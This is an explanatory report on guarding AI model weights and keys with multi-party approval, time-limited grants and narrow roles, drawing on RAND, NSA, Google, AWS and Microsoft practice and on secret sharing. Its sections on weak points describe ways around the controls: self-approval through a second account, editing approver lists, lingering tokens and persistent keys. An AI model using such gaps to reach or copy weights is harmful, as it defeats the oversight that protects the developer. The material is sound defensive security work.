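# Multi-party approval and time-limited access to AI model weights and other sensitive research resources

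## What is protected and the three rules of access

Organizations use multi-party approval and time-limited access to control the use of their most sensitive computer files. Under multi-party approval, an action or permission takes effect only after people other than the requester agree to it. Under time-limited access, a permission expires automatically at a set time. A third, accompanying rule gives each job only the permissions its work needs. An AI developer's most important files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

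Suppose a researcher wants to copy a model's weights to a new computing cluster. Her account received permission to read the weight files when she joined a project last year, and nobody has removed it. She logs in, the storage system finds her account on its list, and the copying starts. No colleague learns of it unless someone happens to read the log. She keeps the permission afterward, even when she moves to another team, and anyone who steals her login can use it too.

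Under the three rules, a researcher's job lets her run experiments through a program that returns the model's outputs, but not read the weight files. To copy them, she files a request that names the model, the destination cluster, the reason and the time she needs, say four hours. A colleague checks that the cluster exists and that the project needs a copy there. If he approves, the system lets her copy only that model to that cluster, records both people's names, and cancels the permission after four hours.

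Each attempt to open a file involves two steps. Authentication verifies the identity behind a request, for instance with a password and a hardware key. Authorization gives that identity access to certain information. The 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, makes the same distinction. All three rules belong to authorization. They limit what an account can do after login, so they still offer some protection if a thief has a working password.

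A grant is a recorded permission for one identity, a person or a program, to take specified actions on a specified resource. Standing access is a grant that stays in force until someone removes it. A time-limited grant, also called just-in-time access, expires automatically. A role is a named bundle of permissions given to everyone who does a certain job. Least privilege is the principle that an identity should hold only the permissions its current task needs. Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one can complete it alone. Multi-party approval is one way to do this; another is to have one team build software and a different team release it. Organizations often also allow break-glass access, which skips the normal approval in an emergency and is reviewed afterwards.

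### Weights, keys, code and ideas

The cost of making a model is concentrated in its weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that studied how to protect weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and, according to RAND, needs only two things besides the weights. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, which the weights themselves might reveal.

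A developer has other things worth stealing besides model weights. Encryption keys decrypt stored weights, so anyone with a key and an encrypted copy has the model. The developer uses a signing key to certify that software is its own, so an attacker who has the key can pass off altered software as genuine. Training code records how the company builds its models, and unpublished methods are the ideas behind the code.

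The access-control system also needs protection. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers or turn off the approval rule can get access without anyone else's approval. Determining who can read a file therefore requires checking who can change the list of readers, and then who can change the list of people with that power. RAND's catalog of 38 ways to steal weights has a separate category for attacks on the access-control system.

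Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are so large. In 2024, RAND put the weights of the largest models at terabytes and expected them to grow. That is too much to memorize, so the weights have to leave over a network or on a storage device. Sending one terabyte takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and more than two hours at one gigabit per second. An architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to remember, as RAND observes, and many more people need to know it. Most work with a model does not require free access to the full weight files, so a developer can keep them in a few guarded stores and apply the three rules at each. The advantage lasts only while there are few copies, since a forgotten copy on a less secure server offers a way around every approval.

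The rules protect ideas much less effectively, because ending someone's access doesn't erase what they have learned. A researcher who reads a design document at five o'clock still knows its contents after the grant expires at six. Narrow roles and approvals can only limit how many people learn a method.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

An insider here is a person with authorized access who misuses it, on purpose or by mistake. A compromised account is a legitimate account that an outsider controls. The three rules protect against malicious insiders, careless insiders and compromised accounts to different degrees.

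Approval is the most effective rule against an employee who means to steal, because he must recruit a colleague or write a request that a colleague will believe. Expiry is less effective, because a thief with a four-hour grant may need only minutes. But it does remove permissions left over from old projects, which he could otherwise use without asking anyone. Narrow roles reduce the number of employees who could try.

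A careless employee might copy weights to the wrong server or paste a key into a shared document. Narrow roles probably help most here, since she cannot mishandle files that her account cannot open. Expiry shortens the period in which a mistake can do harm. An approver who reads the request carefully may notice a wrong destination, but he cannot see mistakes she makes after her access begins.

An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets whatever access grants are active at that moment. Under standing access, the outsider gets everything the employee has accumulated, while under time-limited access there may be no active grants, and the outsider must then file a request in the employee's name. Expiry and approval depend on each other here, because expiry forces the request and approval sends it to a person who may know that the employee is on vacation.

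A rule against insiders also hinders an outsider who poses as one, because the storage system receives the same commands whether a dishonest researcher types them or a stranger does using her login. RAND likewise expects its recommendations on insiders to reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as employees or get into employees' devices. But an outsider who exploits a flaw in the storage software may never need a grant of access, and then neither the approval requirement nor the time limit applies.

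### Who counts in "two-person"

"Two-person" approval may or may not count the requester. In the most common form, one person requests access and another approves it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) uses "two-party control" in this sense, with an employee asking a coworker for time-limited access. Some rules instead require two approvers besides the requester, for a total of three people. A dishonest requester then needs two accomplices instead of one, and an outsider who works entirely through stolen accounts needs three accounts instead of two.

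Rules also differ in what the other person has to do. Some require both people to be present throughout, so that each can watch the other. Software approval often requires only consent beforehand, and nobody has to watch the requester use the access. Requiring both people to be present is stronger in this respect, but it takes much more of their time.

### Where the rules come from

Two of the three rules have a clear source in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which sets out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One is least privilege, which applies to programs as well as people. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". The other is separation of privilege, which holds that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one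 that needs only one. They credited this observation to R. Needham in 1973. Once different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to expose the information. Their examples were a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people each give the correct command.

None of the eight principles sets a time limit, but least privilege implies one, because a job needs no permissions once it ends. The paper's glossary also has a term that describes the approval step well, though it fell out of use. A "prescript" is a rule that a person must follow before gaining access and that creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

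The nuclear rule concerns physical presence. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Defense Carter at the Aspen Security Forum* (2013), Ashton Carter, then the department's second-ranking official, explained that nobody touches a nuclear weapon alone. Two people rated in the same specialty are always there, so that each can understand what the other is doing. "No-alone zones" surround the weapons, and Carter described a red line at Barksdale, where the weapons are, with a warning that anyone who crosses it can get shot. His reason was that there is always "some aberrant individual somewhere". The requirement of a shared specialty also applies to computers, because a second person who cannot understand an action is a poor check on it.

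Carter argued that data needed similar treatment shortly after Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, leaked secret documents to the press. The Department of Defense Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, later put the number of classified and sensitive documents taken at about 1.5 million. Carter said the leak happened because the intelligence agencies had concentrated too much information in one place and because one individual had the authority both to access it and to move it.

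Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that about 1,000 system administrators had that authority in certain sections of the network, The Washington Times (2013) reported. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, one measure under consideration was to require two people of comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone reached highly sensitive data, even for system maintenance. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by Schneier, quotes a news report on the resulting "two-man rule", which let an administrator access or move key information only with another administrator present. The practical obstacle was staffing. Alexander spoke of some 15,000 sites to fix, and CBS News quoted him as saying that some small sites had only one system administrator.

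After the leak, the NSA drew up 40 security measures. The Inspector General's audit of August 2016 examined seven that concerned privileged access, meaning access beyond what normal work requires. It found that the agency had only partly put two-person control in place for data centers and machine rooms. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and unsecured equipment inside these rooms.

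The NSA's attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went worse. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many it had, and officials no longer had the spreadsheet behind their first count. The agency removed some users' privileges, made them reapply with a justification, and reported a reduction. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) likewise described the agency as having culled its system administrators. But the auditors found that the total number of privileged users rose steadily once people began to re-enroll. The NSA replied that no measure could eliminate insider risk and that its layered defenses had reduced it significantly. The auditors agreed that the risk could not be eliminated but maintained that the agency could have done more. The precedent is therefore mixed for AI developers. Even an intelligence agency with a strong motive struggled to apply a two-person rule across a large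 organization, and the number of privileged users subject to the rule was growing.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on the attacker it expects, and RAND grades security on that basis. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs. At SL2 it can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers, at SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state-sponsored groups. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. RAND lists least privilege at SL1 and first lists multi-party authorization at SL3, which is also the first level that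 covers insiders.

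## How a second person's approval is enforced

A company can require employees by policy to get a colleague's approval before copying a sensitive file, and trust them to comply. It can also build systems that block copying until the colleague approves. These systems need several checks in sequence, and a gap in any of them lets one person copy the file without approval.

Google has published two detailed designs of this kind. One is in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book of advice from Google's engineers by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues. The other covers changes to software. Google (2019) announced it on its security blog that December, and Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes it as of May 2024 (Borg is the system that runs programs across Google's data centers). Lees and Chuvakin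 (2025) presented it again as Google's practice that November. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft also sell approval systems to other companies, and their undated product documentation shows how these systems handle a request.

### One request, step by step

The researcher who wants to copy a model's weights to a new cluster starts by filling in a form with at least her identity, the resource (one model's weight files), the operation (a copy to a named cluster), the reason and the duration. A sample record in Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* has similar fields. In it, Cruz requests the storage administrator role on one project for one hour in order to rename a file "to mitigate issue #312". Alex denies the request 96 seconds later because someone has already resolved the issue.

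A free-text reason is easy to invent, so Barrett and colleagues recommend a structured one, such as a support ticket or incident number, because software can check that the ticket exists and concerns the data in question. The researcher could give the number of the ticket used to order the new cluster.

The software then checks the request against its policy before asking anyone to approve it. In AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the process begins only if the requester already has permission for the operation, so approval is an extra condition on using that permission. With Google Cloud's tool, by contrast, the requester doesn't yet have the role, and a standing rule lists who may request it and the maximum time they may have it. Approval grants the permission, and the tool later removes it.

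Next, the software has to find an eligible approver. Google Cloud does not let requesters approve their own requests and lets each approver approve only once. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, an organization can require two successive rounds with up to five approvals in each. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a named team of N approvers, of whom M must agree, such as three of five. An AWS request lapses after 24 hours, and a missing response counts as a rejection, so an attacker gains nothing by making a request while the approvers are away.

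A good approver understands the work but has no stake in approving it. Google's rules for code prioritize expertise by requiring a system's owners to approve any change to it. The approver must also be free to refuse, because if nobody can say no, Barrett and colleagues write, the system "is of little value". They point out that an engineer may hesitate to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at the desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterward, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

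AWS shows approvers the requester's identity and comments, the operation, the time, and the account and region the request came from. A colleague deciding whether to approve a transfer of model weights would also want to know who controls the destination.

The approver also needs a screen he can trust. Large companies tend to manage all their workstations the same way, so malware that takes over one may well take over his. In what Barrett and colleagues call three-factor authorization, Google sends a risky request to the requester's own phone, where the company allows fewer apps and network connections. A separate service then signs a statement that she saw and confirmed the request. This stops malware from filing requests in her name but doesn't help if she is the thief, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a colleague's approval.

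### Binding the approval to the exact request

The system must attach an approval to the request's content, so that any later edit to the request cancels the approval. Suppose the colleague approves a copy to a cluster he knows, and the system records only that the request with that ID number is approved. The researcher, or a thief using her login, could then change the destination to another server, and the request would still count as approved.

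The system ties a colleague's approval to one exact request by having him sign a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest, which is often 256 bits long. The same message always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages that share one. The system writes the fields of request R in a fixed order and computes the digest D = H(R). The colleague reads the fields, and his device signs D with a private key that only this device holds. When the copying program later presents a request R′, the storage system computes H(R′) from the operation requested and checks the colleague's signature against it. If someone has changed the destination, H(R′) differs from D, the signature doesn't match, and the storage system refuses the request. Correcting a mistake also changes the digest, so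 a researcher who mistyped the cluster's name has to ask for approval again.

The digest protects only the fields it covers. If the request names a script but leaves out its contents, the requester can rewrite the script under the same name after approval. The fields should also include a unique number and an end time, or she could present the same approval again next month.

Google Cloud sells a service that comes close to this design. It keeps encryption keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that hold keys and use them internally. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes how an administrator proposes an operation, which creates an unchangeable snapshot of the system's state. Nobody can run the operation until the required number of administrators have signed challenges, each with a separate key. The proposal expires after 24 hours. AWS has a simpler safeguard.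 It holds the operation in a pending state and runs it automatically once enough approvals arrive, so the requester can't submit a different command. This works as long as nobody tampers with the AWS software.

Software also needs a link between the approved code and the program that runs, because reviewers read source code but machines run a binary built from it. At Google, an isolated build system that employees cannot alter issues a signed certificate for every build. The certificate lists the sources and the hash of the resulting binary, so a binary that is changed later no longer matches its certificate. The payments company Block added a similar check to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running packaged programs. Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ* explains that the check is needed because Kubernetes by default runs a package even if nobody reviewed it or someone "swapped" it after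 review.

A second person's approval helps only if the system that guards the resource checks for it. Borg's central controller checks whether a program meets the policy before issuing the credentials the program needs to reach other services, even when the employee deploying it is otherwise authorized. AWS checks the requester's own permission again at execution, so someone who lost that permission while waiting cannot use the approval.

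The last step is to log the request, its digest, both people and the outcome, including refusals. Barrett and colleagues find logs most useful when they record one exact action, such as installing a configuration file with a given hash. An entry showing only that an administrator opened a session gives little information about what they did. Barrett and colleagues also want approval records to be permanent and tamper-resistant, since a thief who can edit the log can remove the request from it.

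### Four things a person can approve

An approver may be asked to agree to a period of access, a single command, a code change or the use of a key. The approver can judge much more about some of these requests than others.

An approver who grants a period of access can judge whether the person should have the role now, but not what she will do with it. Cruz wanted to rename one file, but an hour as storage administrator would have allowed far more. Work done during that hour is unsupervised unless someone watches it live, and recordings are a weak substitute. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record what administrators type.

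Approval of a single command is much narrower. The approver sees one action with all its details, such as "copy model A to cluster B". Google routes risky administrative actions through "safe proxies", intermediate programs through which employees review, approve and run them. This works best where each tool does only one thing, because the approver learns almost nothing from a command that starts a general-purpose program. The approval doesn't cover what happens to the copy after it reaches cluster B, or the combined effect of several commands that each look harmless. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, describes how an attacker could combine individually authorized operations in AI chips to smuggle out data. Single-command approval also interrupts colleagues most often.

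A code change gives the approver the most to examine. The approver can read the program's logic at their own pace, and one approval covers every later run. Google requires at least one engineer other than the author to approve most changes, and it treats changes to a program's settings the same way. The approver does not see the data the program will process, however, and may overlook a flaw, so Google advises using code review as one of several layers of defense.

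The exceptions matter more for AI developers. Google Cloud says that the iterative development of machine-learning code is poorly suited to human review before deployment, and that it uses other controls there, which it does not specify. Much of the work at an AI company is of this kind, because a researcher may change an experiment many times a day. Thiergart and colleagues propose that only tested and signed code run where it can reach the weights directly, with no interactive programming allowed there. Researchers would experiment in a separate part of the network. This makes review feasible, but it would slow down anyone whose experiments need the weights.

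The use of a key is the hardest of the four for an approver to judge. If a developer encrypts its stored weights, the approver can see who wants to decrypt which file and when, but not what the receiving program will do with the decrypted weights. Some products do not require a second person's approval to use a key. In Google Cloud's HSM service, a group of administrators must approve operations such as disabling or deleting the service or replacing an administrator's key, but developers create keys and use them to encrypt and decrypt without group approval.

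For weights, it seems best to approve individual commands for rare exports and to review the code of programs that load the weights every day. Approving a period of access is the fallback for work that nobody can specify in advance.

### Enforcement by software and by cryptography

Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to authorize operations on weights and on the keys that protect them. To enforce this, they accept either approval software or cryptography that splits a secret between people.

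Approval software stores each decision in a database and grants access once there are enough approvals. It lets an organization replace an absent approver, show the reason for a request, or require more approvals for a riskier file. But anyone who controls the software or its database can record an approval that nobody gave. Requiring signatures from the approvers' own devices makes this harder, because a database administrator cannot forge them, but someone who alters the program that checks the signatures can still bypass them. Splitting the key among several people prevents this bypass, because no usable key exists until enough of them contribute.

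The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It divides a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. To require two people out of three, the dealer (the person or machine that divides the secret) chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one person cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

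Take the secret 7 and a slope chosen at random, say 3. The line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, with all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Then:

- f(1) = 10, so one person receives the share (1, 10).
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2, so another receives (2, 2).
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5, so the third receives (3, 5).

The dealer now destroys the secret and the slope. Any two people can find the slope from their points and follow the line back to x = 0:

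- From (1, 10) and (2, 2), the slope is (2 − 10)/(2 − 1) = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. The secret is 10 − 3 × 1 = 7.
- From (2, 2) and (3, 5), the slope is (5 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 3. The secret is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.
- From (1, 10) and (3, 5), the slope is (5 − 10)/(3 − 1) = −5/2. Since −5 equals 6 modulo 11, this is 6/2 = 3, and the secret is 10 − 3 × 1 = 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The holder of (1, 10) knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. The slope would be 10 if the secret were 0, 9 if it were 1, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, each possible secret remains as likely as before. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime number, which makes guessing the secret impractical. To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, and in general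 a polynomial of degree M − 1 to require M people.

Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* describes the method's use in a commercial product. The customer supplies at least three key pairs, and the service uses Shamir's algorithm to encrypt a file that can be used to rebuild the customer's entire key store. Microsoft recommends requiring at least three people to cooperate, although its example requires only two out of four. It also recommends keeping each private key offline on a separate device, in a safe at a different location. If an attacker obtains the file and enough keys, the customer must decrypt all the affected data and start again with a new key store.

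Secret sharing is vulnerable when the key is used, because two people must combine their shares on one machine, which then holds the whole key. Malware on that machine, or a dishonest operator, can copy the key and use it from then on without a second person's approval.

Threshold signatures avoid this because nobody ever reassembles the key. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into the signature that the whole key would have produced. This is possible in the example above because the key is a weighted sum of the shares 10 and 2, with 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose that signing a request with digest 4 meant multiplying the key by 4, so that the correct signature is 7 × 4 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. One holder computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, and the other computes −1 × 2 × 4 = −8. Both results equal 3 modulo 11, so they add up to 6,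 and neither holder has learned the key or the other's share.

This toy version is insecure because anyone who sees the signature can divide it by 4 to find the key. Real schemes hide the key, for instance by putting it in an exponent, which nobody knows how to recover efficiently. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the whole key. Each signature then requires fresh consent to one particular digest, and a storage system can verify it like any ordinary signature.

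Similar schemes exist for decryption, but they have less benefit for weights because whoever receives the decrypted model can copy it, even though the key stays divided. Cryptography can also require a certain number of keys, but it cannot ensure that a request is sensible or that the keyholders looked at it.

### Weak points in the design

Systems that bar people from approving their own requests usually check that the requesting and approving accounts are different, so an engineer with both an ordinary account and an administrator account could request with one and approve with the other. Google Cloud lets organizations appoint software agents as approvers, for instance to check that a ticket exists, but an employee who controls the agent also controls its approval. Organizations can close both gaps by linking every account to a person, counting approvals by person, and excluding any account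 the requester can operate. Where approvers sign with keys, Google Cloud and Microsoft warn against letting one person hold enough keys to meet the approval requirement.

Control over the list of approvers is just as useful to a thief, who can add an accomplice or a stolen account. AWS calls its approval teams "self-protecting" because, once a team is active, an administrator's changes to its members or the number of approvals it requires take effect only with the team's approval. When a customer first registers the approvers' keys with Google Cloud's HSM service, all the approvers must sign, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*. The login system needs the same protection because it determines who passes as an approver. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese technology company, reports that the data company Snowflake therefore also requires approval for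 changes to login settings.

Requiring approval for changes to the approver list can also lock out the list's owners. If too many approvers leave, too few remain to approve their replacements, and Google states that it cannot help customers who have lost too many keys. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends sending a test request every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond.

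Some attackers will look for a way to reach the resource without passing the approval check. A technician, for instance, may be able to read the disks directly. To prevent this, the resource should reject every request that doesn't come through the one approved path. Google suggests this for code, with a repository that accepts changes only from the review system. Sensitive servers can likewise accept requests only from the proxy that enforces approval. Google Cloud's access tool has a related weakness. It works by adding and removing permissions that administrators can also edit by other means, and Google Cloud warns that the tool may malfunction if they do. Organizations therefore also need to search regularly for permissions that nobody approved.

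An administrator of the approval system might lower the required number of approvals, use the access and then restore the old setting. Dividing the administrator's powers guards against this. Google Cloud's HSM service has separate permissions for proposing, approving and executing an operation, and Google Cloud advises spreading them over at least two people. Microsoft's key service separates permission to manage the service from access to its keys. At Google, the policy governing which code may run is itself code, so changing it requires another engineer's review. Customers of Google Cloud's HSM service also create their approval keys outside Google's cloud, so Google's administrators can't approve operations.

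### Emergency access

Approval systems can fail, and approvers are sometimes unavailable. If a faulty update makes the authorization system reject everyone, it also locks out the engineers who could repair it. Organizations therefore keep a way to bypass normal approval, which is also the route a thief would most want to use.

Barrett and colleagues would generally restrict the emergency path to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. On networks where a user's location normally gives them no extra trust, they advise making the path available only from "panic rooms", specific places with additional physical access controls. They also recommend testing it regularly so that it works when needed.

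At Google, a developer who needs to run unreviewed software in an emergency must set a special flag and give a justification. The system logs the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code, then notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Notifying both is safer because someone misusing the flag may belong to the owning team. A separate check runs at least once a day and alerts the owners to programs started this way.

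Later review keeps emergency access from becoming routine. At Google, a team may go through the past week's emergency uses at its weekly meeting. Teammates know what the outage required, so they can notice a colleague who keeps opening a resource unrelated to it. If the same task repeatedly requires emergency access, the team should build a normal tool for it. A central group looks for intruders who move between teams' systems, which no single team would notice. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that takes audits seriously, the reviews become a formality and people use emergency access habitually.

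Reviewing emergency access afterward works much better for outages than for theft. A team can reverse a bad configuration later, but it cannot undo the theft of weights, and a thief can copy out a terabyte over a fast connection before anyone reads the alarm. An AI developer could therefore let its emergency role restart servers and roll back changes but not read or export weights.

Emergency access could also require a second person. Monzo (2023), a British bank, designed its emergency access to require two engineers to raise their privileges together when an incident needs a change that no automated process covers. If an attacker takes over a customer's AWS account, the customer can reach their backups from a clean account, but only after an approval team agrees (AWS, 2025).

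## How access expires and roles are kept narrow

After a colleague approves a request, the system has to limit what the requester can do and end the access on time. Ending access is complicated because the permission, the credential that proves it and the connection that uses it can last for different lengths of time.

### Eligibility and activation

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, which handles time-limited access in its cloud, distinguishes between being eligible for a role and holding it. An eligible employee can activate the role when she needs it but has none of its permissions until then. Microsoft gives the example of someone who only occasionally manages Microsoft 365 features. The organization could make him eligible for a narrower role, such as Exchange Online Administrator, instead of making him a permanent Global Administrator, a role that also affects other services.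 Google Cloud calls the rule that makes people eligible an "entitlement".

To activate a role in Microsoft's service, the employee picks it from the roles she is eligible for, confirms her identity with a second factor such as a code on her phone, and enters a reason. She can also set a later start time and limit the role to particular resources. The service then adds her to the role within seconds, unless the role requires approval. The organization sets the maximum duration of an activation, which can be from one to 24 hours.

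In sample records from Microsoft's documentation, a user is eligible for a role for almost two years and activates it for five hours. Nobody approves this activation, because approval is a separate setting. An organization can therefore put time limits on access without requiring a second person to approve it. In that case, a thief who controls an eligible account and its second factor can activate the role alone.

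When the activation period ends, the service removes the employee from the role within seconds. If she finishes early, she can give up the role then, and Google Cloud suggests that organizations recommend this.

Eligibility can expire too. Microsoft notifies the employee and the administrators 14 days before it ends and again one day before. During those 14 days, the employee can request an extension. After eligibility expires, she has to request a renewal, and an administrator must enter new dates. Only two senior types of administrator can approve either request.

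In Microsoft's system, a single administrator can extend someone's role without approval, and the other administrators only receive a notice. An administrator who approves an extension can also change the role from eligible to active, so the employee no longer has to activate it. Microsoft intends this option for short tasks, such as one day's work. A thief with an administrator's account could use it to turn temporary access into standing access, so an AI developer would want a second person to approve extensions as well as activations.

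### Four clocks

Four clocks determine how long someone can use a resource:

- **Eligibility** is the period in which she may request the role, often months or years.
- **The grant** is the period in which she holds the role, usually hours.
- **The token** is the credential that her computer presents with each request. At Microsoft it lasts one hour by default.
- **The open session** is a connection she has already made, such as a file transfer. It may continue until someone closes it.

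Tokens have their own expiry time because of how systems check them. After login, a central service issues a signed token containing the user's identity and the token's expiry time. A storage system can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the central service. This is fast and lets work continue if the central service fails briefly, but the storage system may miss changes made after the central service issued the token.

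Suppose a researcher has a four-hour grant that starts at noon, and tokens last one hour. At 3:59 her computer requests a new token and gets one because the grant is still active. The grant ends at 4:00, but the token works until 4:59 unless the storage system rechecks the grant. In general, access can last almost as long as the grant and one token lifetime combined, in this case five hours. At 100 gigabits per second, the extra 59 minutes are enough to copy about 44 terabytes. If she starts a transfer at 4:58 and the system checks tokens only at the start of a transfer, the copying can continue after 4:59.

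The longer a token lasts, the longer it can keep working after the approved access period ends. On AWS, role credentials last one hour by default, but an organization can raise this to 12 hours, which AWS describes as convenient for users. A 12-hour token issued at 3:59 p.m. would work until 3:59 the next morning.

The simplest way to keep a token from outlasting its grant is to make it expire no later than the grant does, so that a token issued at 3:59 under a grant ending at 4:00 lasts one minute. Shortening the lifetime of all tokens also helps, but Microsoft tried this and found that it made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without eliminating the risk.

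Another remedy is for the resource to recheck permissions. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS cannot revoke temporary credentials after issuing them, but it evaluates their permissions each time someone uses them, so removing those permissions makes even a valid credential useless.

Not every AWS feature works this way. In *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the S3 Access Grant*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer forum, a customer deleted a grant to stored files and found that credentials issued under it still worked. The replies suggested shortening the credentials' lifetime to the minimum of 15 minutes or, in an emergency, adding a rule to the storage that blocks the role. A developer therefore has to test, for each resource it uses, what happens when access expires.

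Microsoft lets some of its services reject a token before it expires. A central service sends them a message when, for example, an administrator disables an account or someone changes a password. Because these services no longer rely on expiry alone, Microsoft extends the lifetime of their tokens to as much as 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". Security then depends on the service receiving the right message, and Microsoft does not list the end of a time-limited role among the events that trigger one.

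For model weights, the storage system could check that the grant is still valid before sending each piece of a file. With one-gigabyte pieces, a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would require a check every 0.08 seconds, so copying would stop almost as soon as the storage system was notified that the grant had ended.

### Revoking access early

An administrator who suspects theft cannot wait for access to expire and has to revoke it early. Revocation must cut off the access governed by each of the four time limits, but the usual commands often do this for only one or two.

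Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), an article on a security blog, explains that disabling an account does not immediately end access to applications that do not receive Microsoft's revocation messages. A user's computer holds a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. When an administrator disables the account and revokes the refresh tokens, an attacker cannot get new access tokens, but one already stolen works for up to 90 minutes more.

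On AWS, disabling a user's account may not stop them from gaining new access. AWS warns that a user who still has the company's login portal open can keep taking on new roles until an administrator removes their role assignments.

Ending current sessions is also not enough by itself. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a command that blocks everyone who took on a role before a certain moment. It does not affect anyone who takes on the role more than about 30 seconds after the command, so honest users can resume work, but a thief who can still log in can also return. The administrator therefore has to remove the thief's eligibility for the role before ending the thief's sessions.

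Google Cloud lets users schedule grants up to seven days ahead, but according to Google Cloud's *Revoke grants in Privileged Access Manager*, administrators can revoke only active grants. After revoking a suspicious grant, they should check whether the same account has another grant scheduled to start.

Some products deal with tokens and sessions together. Teleport, an access-control software company, offers a "lock" on a user, role, server or device. The lock ends all existing sessions involving the locked item and rejects new ones.

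Even a correctly made access change takes time to reach every server. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* (last updated in August 2026), a direct edit to an access policy usually takes effect in two minutes but can take seven minutes or more. Removing someone from a group that has access usually takes several minutes but can take hours or longer, and removals are generally slower than additions. Microsoft's revocation messages can take up to 15 minutes, and changes in group membership can take up to a day. Microsoft removes an expired or deactivated role within seconds, but an application that has stored the user's old role may still let the user in.

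For access to weights, it seems better to grant roles to individuals than to groups, because removing someone then does not depend on group updates, which are slower. This gives up the convenience of changing permissions for all of a group's members at once.

Revoking access would not stop a quick thief. Google Cloud usually takes two minutes to apply a revocation, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 1.5 terabytes in that time. Revocation is more useful against someone who is still exploring the network or copying slowly to avoid notice.

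### What outlives a grant

Even if all four clocks stop on time, three things can remain.

After a grant expires, the storage system can block further requests, but it can't control a copy already saved on someone's laptop. Only limits that apply during the grant help with such copies, such as letting a program use the weights in place without letting the researcher download them.

Someone with temporary administrator access can create another way in that still works after the access expires. On Google Cloud, for instance, a user can store a login key on a virtual machine. For one kind of key, Google Cloud checks the user's permission only when the user uploads it. The key then works until someone removes it or deletes the machine, even if the user's account is suspended. A thief with an hour of access could add such a key and return a month later. Temporary roles should therefore exclude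 the power to create keys or grant permissions wherever possible. Where a task requires this power, a program can list everything the user created while they had access, and a colleague can decide what to keep.

A researcher might start a program that reads weights all night, though her access expires before it finishes. If the program uses her credentials, it may fail when they expire. If it uses a separate account belonging to the cluster, it continues. The system that starts jobs therefore needs a rule for whether each job stops when the grant ends or continues under its own identity.

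### Identities for machines

A training run that lasts several weeks should have its own machine identity, an account that belongs to a program. If a six-week run used its creator's login, the creator would need a grant of at least six weeks, which defeats the purpose of time limits. The run might fail if she left the company and an administrator disabled her account. The program would also have all her permissions, including many it did not need, and the log would not show whether she or the program had opened a file.

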